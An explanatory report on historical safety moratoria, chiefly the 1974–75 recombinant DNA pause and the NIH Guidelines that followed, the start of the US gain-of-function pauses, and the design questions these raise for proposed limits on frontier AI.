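# Historical moratoria adopted because safety evidence was lacking

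## What is a safety moratorium, and what are its parts?

A safety moratorium is a temporary stop to an activity, put in place because nobody has yet shown that the activity is safe enough to continue. Scientists, governments and regulators have resorted to such pauses since the middle of the twentieth century, in fields that otherwise have little in common. Five kinds show the range:

- In 1974 a committee of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources), and most of that pause ended after a conference in February 1975.
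- From 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld money from certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a virus more dangerous or help it spread, on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors for a time.
- Aviation regulators ground a type of aircraft, forbidding every plane of that design to fly, when crashes or near misses point to a fault that nobody has yet explained or fixed.
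- Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, although it never formally decided to stop.

Proposals to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise the same design questions. Most of these limits are meant to end eventually, but Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that few people have worked out what should end them.

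### Pauses, bans, rules and delays

The word "moratorium" goes back to Roman law, where an emperor could grant a debtor more time to pay. The modern sense is much wider. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, by the legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016), defines a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity. The prohibition must be provisional, but a permanent ban may follow it, or the activity may resume, with or without new controls.

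Germ line gene therapy, which changes DNA that a patient's children would inherit, illustrates the differences, because several countries had taken positions on it by the 1990s. *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan, 1997), a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, compares them. Germany had banned the practice by making it a crime. Britain regulated embryo research through an authority that could license research projects, but not changes to germ line cells. In the United States, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of biomedical research, had written only that it would not "at present" consider proposals, which is close to a moratorium. The committee could drop the phrase after announcing a change of policy, whereas Germany's parliament would have had to amend a statute. The difference began to matter in 1995, when researchers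 proposed a way to spare children an inherited disease of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own genes. Cook-Deegan thought the technique was very likely a crime in Germany, but saw in it little of the moral danger that the bans were meant to prevent.

Whether a measure is called a moratorium or a ban is a poor guide to whether it is temporary. Some moratoria are, in Cook-Deegan's phrase, "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Every year since the mid-1990s, the US Congress has attached a clause to the health budget that denies federal money to research that destroys human embryos. The clause expires with each budget, but Congress always renews it, so it is temporary only in form. A temporary moratorium can also be called a ban. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, Lander, Baylis and colleagues (2019) explicitly said they did not mean a permanent ban, but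 Science News called their proposal a ban in *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies*.

A moratorium requires someone to refrain from an activity, which a mere delay does not. The countries that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 thought mining too contentious to discuss and left it out, which postponed the question but restrained no one. By 1976 companies had become interested, and the treaty's members adopted a moratorium by agreeing to hold off exploration while they negotiated rules. Whether a moratorium exists is sometimes disputed. The European Union officially maintained that there had never been one on GM crops, only the "normal process of assessment". Most observers say there was a de facto moratorium, a stop that operates in practice although no body has formally adopted it.

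### Scope, actors and termination conditions

According to Herzog and Parson, anyone who sets up a moratorium has to specify at least three things: which activities it covers, who adopts it and whom it binds, and how it ends.

The 1974 pause covered only the two types of experiment that the committee judged most hazardous. Any pause meant to manage a risk needs a boundary like this, so that it stops the dangerous work without also stopping the research that would reveal how dangerous the work is. The boundary was fairly easy to draw in laboratory biology, since the main danger was a leak and people can study containment without running the risky experiments. Herzog and Parson contrast this with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Learning about a large intervention of that kind may require small outdoor ones, which differ from it only in degree.

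A moratorium with too wide a boundary stops valuable research, while one with too narrow a boundary misses new methods, as happened with cloning laws that named particular techniques and did not cover later ones. A cap on the computing power used to train AI models would also miss new methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the historical fall in the computation needed for a given capability at a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match an earlier model after three years with about one twenty-seventh of the computation, so a fixed cap would slow progress without halting it.

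The biologists who adopted the 1974 pause were largely the same people it bound, and they had little except persuasion and reputation to enforce it. The US government's 2014 pause bound researchers who held federal grants, and the government could enforce it by withholding money. The government could only ask privately funded laboratories to join.

Sometimes a pause takes effect without anyone adopting it. From the mid-1970s, US regulations allowed federal funding of research on in vitro fertilisation only after review by an Ethics Advisory Board. The government then diverted the board's budget to a new presidential commission, and the board ceased to exist in 1980, leaving no one to approve proposals. Private clinics carried on. Cook-Deegan cites a 1988 finding by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that the government, by withdrawing its money, had lost its most direct means of influencing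 the field.

International pauses have a related weakness because states join them voluntarily. *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment Should Get a Chilly Reception*, a Just Security essay on geoengineering, argues that a negotiated moratorium might constrain only those already inclined to behave responsibly. The prediction is about one technology, but the same worry applies wherever the actors who cause the most concern can decline to sign.

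The termination condition is whatever must happen for the pause to end. It can be a date, an outside fact or a decision by a named body. In January 2012, before the government stepped in, thirty-nine influenza researchers suspended their own gain-of-function work for sixty days. The 1974 committee's pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had developed adequate ways to prevent the new molecules from spreading. The US government's 2014 pause was to last until the government adopted a new federal policy after a period of deliberation.

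A moratorium can also combine conditions. A 1991 protocol bars mining in Antarctica for fifty years, after which a conference of the parties may adopt a mining regime by majority vote. The United States also insisted on a withdrawal clause. If an amendment to set up such a regime fails to enter into force within three years, any party may withdraw and start mining two years later.

Each of these forms has drawbacks. Finke graded several possible conditions for relaxing an international limit on AI training. A fixed date scored high on verifiability, since everyone can tell when it has passed, but low on accuracy, since the risk may not have fallen by then. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could also spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness scored high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability, because the parties could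 disagree about how much progress was enough. These grades are one author's qualitative judgements, but the trade-off is plausible and recurs in the historical cases. Finke also surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before the goal has been reached.

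Moratoria can be compared by their trigger, their scope, their enforcement lever (money, a licence, a certificate, a vote or the opinion of peers), the termination condition their adopters stated, and how they actually ended. The last two should be considered separately because they can differ. The influenza researchers' sixty-day pause became indefinite in March 2012, and they announced a return to work only in early 2013.

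### Three purposes, twelve cases

Scholars have written little about moratoria in general. Cook-Deegan's paper drew its lessons mainly from fetal research and genetic engineering. In *Moratoria in International Politics*, Lieberman, Gray and Groom (2012) compared the European pause on GM products with the international moratorium on commercial whaling, and noted how little earlier research they had to build on. In 2016, Herzog and Parson found no earlier study that drew on more than two cases.

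Lieberman, Gray and Groom compared the European moratorium on GM products with the moratorium on whaling. Officially, both postponed a decision until scientists had done more research. They concluded that, in practice, the European moratorium calmed a political dispute while member states and the United States were pressing the European Union from different sides, and the whaling moratorium expressed moral condemnation of killing whales. The stated reason for a moratorium may therefore be a poor guide to what would persuade people to lift it.

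Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose for much the same reason. They examined twelve cases, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, and derived three ideal types.

| Type | Source of the dispute | Work that goes on during the pause | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Possible harms that are serious and poorly understood | Research, risk assessment, design of controls | Recombinant DNA; gain-of-function research |
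| Principled conflict | Some people think the activity wrong whatever its risks | Continued political struggle | Fetal research |
| Bargaining | Known interests that compete | Negotiation | Antarctic territorial claims; nuclear testing; oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico; complaints under the world trade agreement on intellectual property |

The other five cases are mixed. Whaling, human cloning and the dumping of radioactive waste at sea combine worries about risk with objections of principle. Antarctic mining combines principle with bargaining, and GM crops combine risk management with bargaining. That classification may be too simple for GM crops, since Herzog and Parson themselves include moral principles and distrust of agribusiness among the opponents' motives.

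How a pause can end depends on its type. If the pause is meant to manage risk, new findings or better controls can in theory satisfy everyone. If opponents object on principle, a clean safety record does not answer their objection, and both sides may also fight over the scientific assessment. The type also affects whether researchers support the pause. They may support a risk-management pause because they share the concern, or because they hope to keep control and avoid stricter rules from outside. Herzog and Parson expect them never to support a pause meant to condemn their work.

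The twelve cases include neither the reactor licensing halt nor any aircraft grounding, and all five of the science and technology cases come from biology. Both would count as risk management by purpose, but they fit that type less well in another way. Herzog and Parson present it partly as a solution to a collective-action problem, in which a laboratory that stops alone only falls behind its rivals. A regulator that already controls every licence doesn't have this problem, because it can stop everyone at once.

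Herzog and Parson's twelve cases include only pauses that took effect and that other scholars had already described adequately. Their typology is useful for asking what a given pause was for, but it cannot show how often calls for a pause fail or which type is most common.

### No evidence of safety, or evidence of danger?

A pause can follow either evidence of danger, such as two crashes of the same new aircraft within a few months, or a lack of evidence about safety. In 1974, biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments because they could not tell how likely harm was, although nobody was known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA. The burden of proof, or the duty to produce the evidence, falls on different people in the two cases.

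The burden of proof usually falls on whoever objects to a product. EUR-Lex's summary *The precautionary principle* explains that European consumers must in most cases show that a product is dangerous, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives. The precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious threat before science has established it, can shift the burden for other products too. The producer may then have to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case.

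When the European Commission (2000) announced its guidelines on the precautionary principle, it said that a precautionary measure could stay in place only while the scientific data remained incomplete or inconclusive and the risk remained too high to impose on society. A measure could therefore end because the data had arrived or because the authorities had come to regard the remaining risk as tolerable, which is a political judgement. Precaution does not automatically lead to a moratorium. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle, and reported that most experts do not read it as calling for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

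*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments should set conservative limits rather than risk overshooting, because the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. It is hard to say when an argument from missing safety evidence stops applying, since no assessment removes all uncertainty. Herzog and Parson observe that people who take an extreme precautionary stance can be impossible to tell apart from people who oppose the activity on principle. A moratorium that requires proof of no risk at all is a ban in practice, so the standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden of meeting it.

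In some industries, the producer always bears the burden of showing that a product is safe. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers and a reactor needs a licence before it runs, so a pause in these industries means withdrawing or withholding permission. In most laboratory research, the default is that scientists may proceed unless someone gives a reason to stop. A research moratorium temporarily reverses that default.

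One way to meet the burden is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer or operator writes it, and a regulator or another reviewer checks it for flaws. The argument typically begins with a broad claim, breaks it into narrower ones and supports each of those with tests, calculations or operating records. "Acceptably" safe means that some risk remains, and the stated use matters because evidence from one setting may not apply in another. For example, Finke describes a 2025 test by Zou and colleagues in which testers with good incentives spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. Many had some success, but none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a challenge open to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The 3,000 hours of testing provided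 evidence of what those testers could do in the time they had, but a safety case for public release would have needed much more evidence.

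## What started and ended the 1974–75 pause on recombinant DNA research?

Recombinant DNA often combines material from different species. To make it, a biologist cuts DNA with a restriction enzyme, a bacterial protein that cuts only at a particular sequence, and attaches the fragment to a carrier, or vector, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another). The biologist then puts the vector into a living cell, which copies the foreign fragment as it multiplies. In the early 1970s that cell was usually *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Most laboratories used the K-12 strain, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and could probably no longer live outside a laboratory.

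The microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled that most of the people doing recombinant DNA research came from biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that researchers at the time worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

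### The experiment that raised the alarm

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a culture dish look like tumour cells. In December 1970 his graduate student Janet Mertz began work on putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*, so that the bacteria would produce copies of the genes for cancer research. She described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that a gut bacterium might carry a tumour virus's genes out of the laboratory and into the human population.

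According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg at first saw no real danger. He suspended the work in the winter of 1971 after consulting colleagues. Mertz later assembled the SV40 hybrid in a test tube, but sterilised it instead of putting it into bacteria.

The little evidence that existed was fairly reassuring. In January 1973 Berg helped organise a meeting of about 100 biologists on tumour viruses at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans. Several million people had received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and their cancer rates had not changed. The participants disagreed more about how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale argued that five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of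 DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. Berg compared taking no precautions to playing Russian roulette with other people's welfare. He then had his own staff tested. None was ill, but all had antibodies to SV40, which meant they had been exposed to the virus.

Berg's restraint applied only to his own laboratory, and the technique was becoming easier for everyone else. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found that a restriction enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so that any two pieces cut with it will join. By March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had used EcoRI to combine two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* had copied the combined plasmid.

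### From the Gordon Conference to the Berg letter

Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the remaining participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. In their letter to the Academy's president, Singer and Söll (1973) warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They suggested a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if necessary, but did not ask anyone to stop work.

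The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, researchers were requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, which copied it and transcribed it into RNA. The result suggested that bacteria might also copy dangerous animal genes.

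Berg and six colleagues met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. Zinder, one of the six, is said to have remarked that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. They did so in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), usually called the Berg letter. The committee released it at a press conference on 18 July, and the journal *Science* printed it on 26 July with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer and Cohen. The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

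- **Type 1** covered the construction of new, self-copying plasmids that might bring antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins into bacterial strains that lacked them. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
- **Type 2** covered joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids or other self-copying DNA such as that of another virus.

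Researchers could still link other animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses, but the signatories asked them to weigh such work carefully because animal cells might contain sequences related to tumour viruses. The signatories also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

Under the letter's terms, the pause could end once the hazards had been better evaluated or "adequate methods" existed to prevent the molecules from spreading. Researchers could therefore resume work without learning how dangerous the molecules were, provided they could contain them. Near the end of the letter, the signatories stated the condition more loosely, asking colleagues to wait until someone had attempted to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". They did not say what would count as adequate or who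 would judge. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Some researchers disliked the request. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, called it pompous. The version in *Nature* also omitted a word, which made it appear to forbid his long-standing research. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, by contrast, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his Type 1 experiments and arguing for tighter restrictions. Herzog and Parson conclude that every researcher complied, including those who thought the pause unnecessary. They rely mainly on later accounts by Berg and Singer, who were not neutral, and nobody was inspecting laboratories. But Yi, who is much more critical and documents a later breach of the rules, reports no violation during the pause.

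### A patent filed during the pause

On 24 June 1974, between the meeting at MIT and the publication of the letter, Cohen submitted an invention disclosure for gene cloning to Stanford's licensing office. In November, the university applied for a patent on the basic techniques. The pause covered experiments, so the application did not breach it, but it put two of the signatories in an awkward position. Niels Reimers, who ran the licensing office, noted in a February 1975 memorandum that Stanford was seeking a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow".

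Reimers had assured NIH that Stanford would use its patent rights to prevent misuse, although he conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own conduct. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign papers giving up any claim to be inventors. Berg knew about the application before the Asilomar meeting. Yi cites the historian Matthew Cobb's finding that Berg feared publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety. Helling asked Cohen about the patent at the meeting, but Cohen would not discuss it. The US patent office accepted most of the claims to the process on 31 March 1975, about a month after the scientists had agreed to resume work.

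### What the Asilomar meeting decided

About 150 molecular biologists, about 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had chosen the final list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told the participants that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

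Three working groups presented draft rules, which showed how little anyone knew about the size of the risk. The virus group was split at first. Most members thought that existing safety rules for tumour viruses were enough, but Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer vectors. The plasmid group proposed elaborate restrictions. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they probably had too little. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the pause without the plasmid group's restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in the past six months.

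Scientists had learned very little more about the danger. Progress came instead from biological containment, an idea that Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted at the meeting. It meant crippling the bacteria and vectors so that they would die if they escaped. Until then, most discussion had concerned physical containment, such as safety cabinets, filters and air locks, and Brenner urged using both. A group of virus specialists worked late that night and had drafted a design for a safer vector by morning.

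The organisers proposed matching containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Risk level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
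| Low | Cloning DNA from cold-blooded animals in the safest available host | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Cloning DNA from animal viruses or mammals | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that draws air inward, and hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested hosts |

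Some experiments remained off limits because no available host or laboratory seemed safe enough. These included cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make a harmful product.

The new rules therefore narrowed the moratorium and set conditions on the work they allowed. Most experiments with animal-virus DNA, which the Berg letter had deferred entirely, were now allowed at the moderate level, but only in weakened hosts. Those hosts did not yet exist, so scientists who needed them still had to wait. Berg and colleagues expected the hosts "in the near future" and wanted researchers to test them rigorously before relying on them.

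On the last morning, Brenner proposed a vote on ending the pause and letting work proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority agreed. The participants argued over details until lunch, when Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole provisional statement. Only four or five people opposed it, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The objectors thought the rules too strict or the procedure too hasty. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording, and Lederberg had earlier worried that the plasmid group's recommendations would become legislation.

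Other critics opposed lifting the pause. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, had sent the meeting an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it. Berg later recalled that some scientists and officials were certain that the research was "flirting with disaster".

The pause had lasted seven months. The scientists had made some progress on the letter's second condition, since they had a plan for containing the molecules, but hardly any on the first, which was to evaluate the hazards. Berg and colleagues wrote that this evaluation had proved "extremely difficult" and that their ignorance of the hazards was their reason for caution. They listed unanswered basic questions, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world and whether foreign DNA would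 help or hinder them. The pause ended when researchers accepted controls, although the size of the hazard remained uncertain.

### The NIH Guidelines and the first disputes over them

The NIH advisory committee that Berg's group had requested met on 28 February, the day after the conference closed, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The permanent NIH Guidelines followed in July 1976, more than sixteen months after the Asilomar vote. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological level of containment.

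The physical levels ran from P1 to P4. P1 was ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, and P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding aerosols. P3 required negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, so that air flowed in, not out. P4 required air locks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as in work with the most dangerous known germs.

The biological levels ran from EK1 to EK3, named after *E. coli* K-12. EK1 meant the standard strain, which was already unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 meant a strain with genetic changes that let only one bacterium in 100 million, on average, survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers had to confirm the safety of an EK2 strain by feeding it to animals.

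NIH had authority only over federally funded research, and it chose not to make the guidelines binding regulations. Herzog and Parson explain that officials wanted to keep them flexible and issue them quickly, before support for the voluntary Asilomar rules eroded. All the federal research agencies adopted the guidelines, as did most private biotechnology firms, which hoped to avoid the stricter bills then before Congress, none of which passed.

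Local governments did not always accept the settlement. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, led the opposition. In July 1976, the month NIH issued its guidelines, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended the moratorium while a board heard evidence from both sides. Unlike the people who had judged the rules that ended the first pause, the board's members were local residents who did not do the research. They concluded that the research could go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council ended the moratorium in February 1977 by putting those terms into an ordinance that also covered privately funded work.

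Laboratories working under the guidelines were also competing with each other. At UCSF, Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, was trying to clone the rat insulin gene with the plasmid pBR322. He believed that NIH had approved it, but NIH had not yet certified it. The experiments ran from 16 January to 3 March 1977. The scientists learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones, which they eventually destroyed. When the group published an insulin experiment in *Science*, it reported using a different plasmid, pMB9. NIH had certified pMB9 only three weeks before the group finished, so some people suspected that the experiment had not happened as described. Yi also cites an observer who was in Boyer's UCSF laboratory during that period and found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

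The plasmid apparently harmed no one. Researchers had kept to the voluntary pause, which stopped a few types of experiment for seven months, but under the guidelines they were expected to follow detailed rules for years while racing to develop a valuable drug. Stanford had suggested that its patent could help enforce safety by requiring industrial licensees to follow the guidelines. Yi finds little evidence in the insulin race that this worked.

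### The evidence that came later

NIH organised a risk-assessment workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, more than two years after the pause ended. Specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria reviewed the evidence on *E. coli* K-12, including whether it could survive in the gut and whether added genes could make it cause disease. They concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. This conclusion did not cover other bacteria that researchers might want to use. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the proceedings as *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*.

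Some of this evidence had been available at Asilomar. Anderson and a British colleague presented experiments there indicating that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson notes that the plasmid group's report included similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast to think them through. The Falmouth specialists had more data and, perhaps as important, more experience of disease.

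A second line of research directly tested the original fear about tumour viruses. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents. They checked whether *E. coli* carrying polyoma DNA could infect an animal with the virus. For comparison, they also measured how infectious the virus and its bare DNA were without the bacteria.

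Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, reported that injected viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice. The injected DNA could still infect them at average doses of 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms. Mice that swallowed microgram amounts, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. In companion experiments, live K-12 bacteria carrying polyoma DNA did not infect mice either. This was good evidence against the scenario that had worried Pollack, in which someone swallows bacteria carrying viral genes.

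The historian Susan Wright argues that the scientists who planned the test had made a reassuring result more likely. Grist reports that she read the transcript of a planning meeting at which participants chose weakened bacteria, although one of them admitted that using known pathogens made more scientific sense. Another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also says that even the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours. Her criticism of the design is strong if the test was meant to find the worst that recombinant DNA could do, but it is weaker as a criticism of the rules, because laboratories following the guidelines would also be using weakened bacteria.

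By the time the polyoma results came out in 1979, four years after Asilomar, NIH had already begun to relax the guidelines. It had started revising them within months of issuing them, but according to Fredrickson the Asilomar restrictions did not loosen in substance until the end of 1978. Besides Falmouth, the discovery of introns helped. These are stretches within the genes of animals and other higher organisms that the cell has to remove before it can use the genetic message. Bacteria cannot remove introns, so they were unlikely to make a harmful protein from an unaltered animal gene.

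In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters blames the slow relaxation partly on the guidelines, which lacked a clear process for timely revision. Proposals to relax them could therefore look like attempts to break them. By early 1979 even Singer was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough. NIH relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 it had delegated most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together set the research back by two or three years at most.

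Waiting for evidence was also a problem because the rules often restricted the experiments that could have shown how dangerous recombinant DNA was. Fredrickson writes in the memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". In 1974, Berg's committee had asked for a research programme on the hazards, but the main results arrived long after most laboratories had gone back to work.

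### The dispute over scientific self-regulation

Historians have criticised Asilomar more for what its organisers left out than for its safety rules. In his opening remarks, Baltimore excluded the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of gene splicing. He thought the ethical and political questions about altering humans could obscure the technical discussion. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but did not invite him after he proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control research. As a result, participants discussed accidents but said almost nothing about deliberate misuse.

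A second criticism concerns the researchers' motives. Herzog and Parson think that they were genuinely cautious but also wanted to manage the risk themselves before others imposed clumsier restrictions. Fredrickson's account supports this, though it is sympathetic to the scientists. On the evening before the final vote, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the participants, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" and show that they could finish what they had begun. Mertz, however, had concluded from her own abandoned experiment that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit.

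Yi adds that the debate about safety distracted attention from commerce. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and the guidelines then affected which firm first produced human insulin in bacteria. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, but Genentech avoided this requirement by building an artificial gene from chemicals, and it succeeded in 1978. Yi shows convincingly that the meeting did not address commercial interests that some of its leading participants knew about. This does not show that those interests weakened the safety rules, and in this case strict rules helped Genentech.

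Berg later said that recombinant DNA may owe much of its success to the scientists' early decision to err on the safe side, according to the National Library of Medicine. The library itself says that the pause slowed research only briefly, and that the common rules then helped the work move forward and calmed public fears. Laboratories have since performed millions of experiments without a hazardous incident, which suggests that the original fears were too great. Berg's committee could not have known that in 1974, so the later safety record is a poor reason to call the pause a mistake.

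It is harder to tell whether the pause earned the public's trust, because nobody knows how people would have reacted without it. Fredrickson describes about five years of "recriminations and anxiety" after Asilomar, with hearings, lawsuits and draft legislation. Some of that hostility came from people who had learned of the danger from the scientists' warning and then saw the same scientists decide that the work could resume.

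## What started and ended the US pause on funding gain-of-function research?

In 2011, two groups of virologists announced that they had deliberately given a bird flu virus a dangerous new ability to study it, whereas biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had worried about creating a dangerous organism by accident. The term "gain-of-function" covers any change that gives an organism or virus a new or stronger ability, so only some of this research carries the risks that led to the pauses. Virologists who do the riskier experiments hope to learn which natural viruses could start a pandemic and help prepare vaccines and drugs in advance.

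### The bird flu experiments and the voluntary pause

The two groups, in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, altered H5N1, a highly pathogenic bird flu virus, so that it could pass between mammals. US and Dutch regulators at first tried to limit what the groups could publish, but both papers came out in 2012. As Herzog and Parson recount, some critics feared that terrorists or armies would use the published results. Others thought an escape of the virus would be so dangerous that nobody should do the experiments. The researchers replied that they were managing the risks adequately and that the work was essential for preventing and responding to outbreaks.

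In January 2012, thirty-nine influenza researchers suspended gain-of-function work for sixty days. They wanted time "to explain the public health benefits of this work", to describe their safety measures, and to let governments and other organisations review their policies. None of this required finding out how dangerous the altered virus was, whereas the Berg letter of 1974 had named a better evaluation of the hazards as one way for its pause to end. One participant in the 2012 pause later said that the public had "needed reassurance and justification about these experiments".

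The pause became open-ended in March. Over the rest of the year, the researchers and regulators discussed safety at several meetings, including a two-day international workshop at NIH in December, while the World Health Organization and several countries worked on guidelines. In January 2013 the researchers announced that they would resume work in countries that had approved such guidelines. Nobody had yet completed the risk assessment that NIH had called for, and most countries had no specific rules. Yandell reported at the time, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, that the United States released two policy documents on 21 February, a month after the pause ended.

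The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson wrote in *Nature* that many influenza scientists had used the pause for "an academic exercise of self-justification" when they should have been seeking advice and encouraging debate. Only one of the meetings involved a broader range of people, and a past president of the Royal Society judged there that lifting the moratorium was probably more dangerous than keeping it. Herzog and Parson largely agree with the critics, and think the researchers saw unfounded fear as the main problem and used the moratorium to educate the public and officials while keeping control of the decision. The researchers' own statement supports this, since they announced at the outset that they would explain the benefits. But they also invited governments to review their policies and made their return to work depend on national guidelines, which gave outsiders some say.

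### The 2014 accidents and the funding pause

In 2014 a series of accidents came to light at US government laboratories. In one, staff were exposed to anthrax, and in another, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage facility, according to Grens's *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens*. These accidents made it harder to trust even the government's own laboratories to contain dangerous germs, though neither involved an altered influenza virus or provided new evidence about what such a virus would do if it escaped. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gave these incidents as the reason for reassessing the research.

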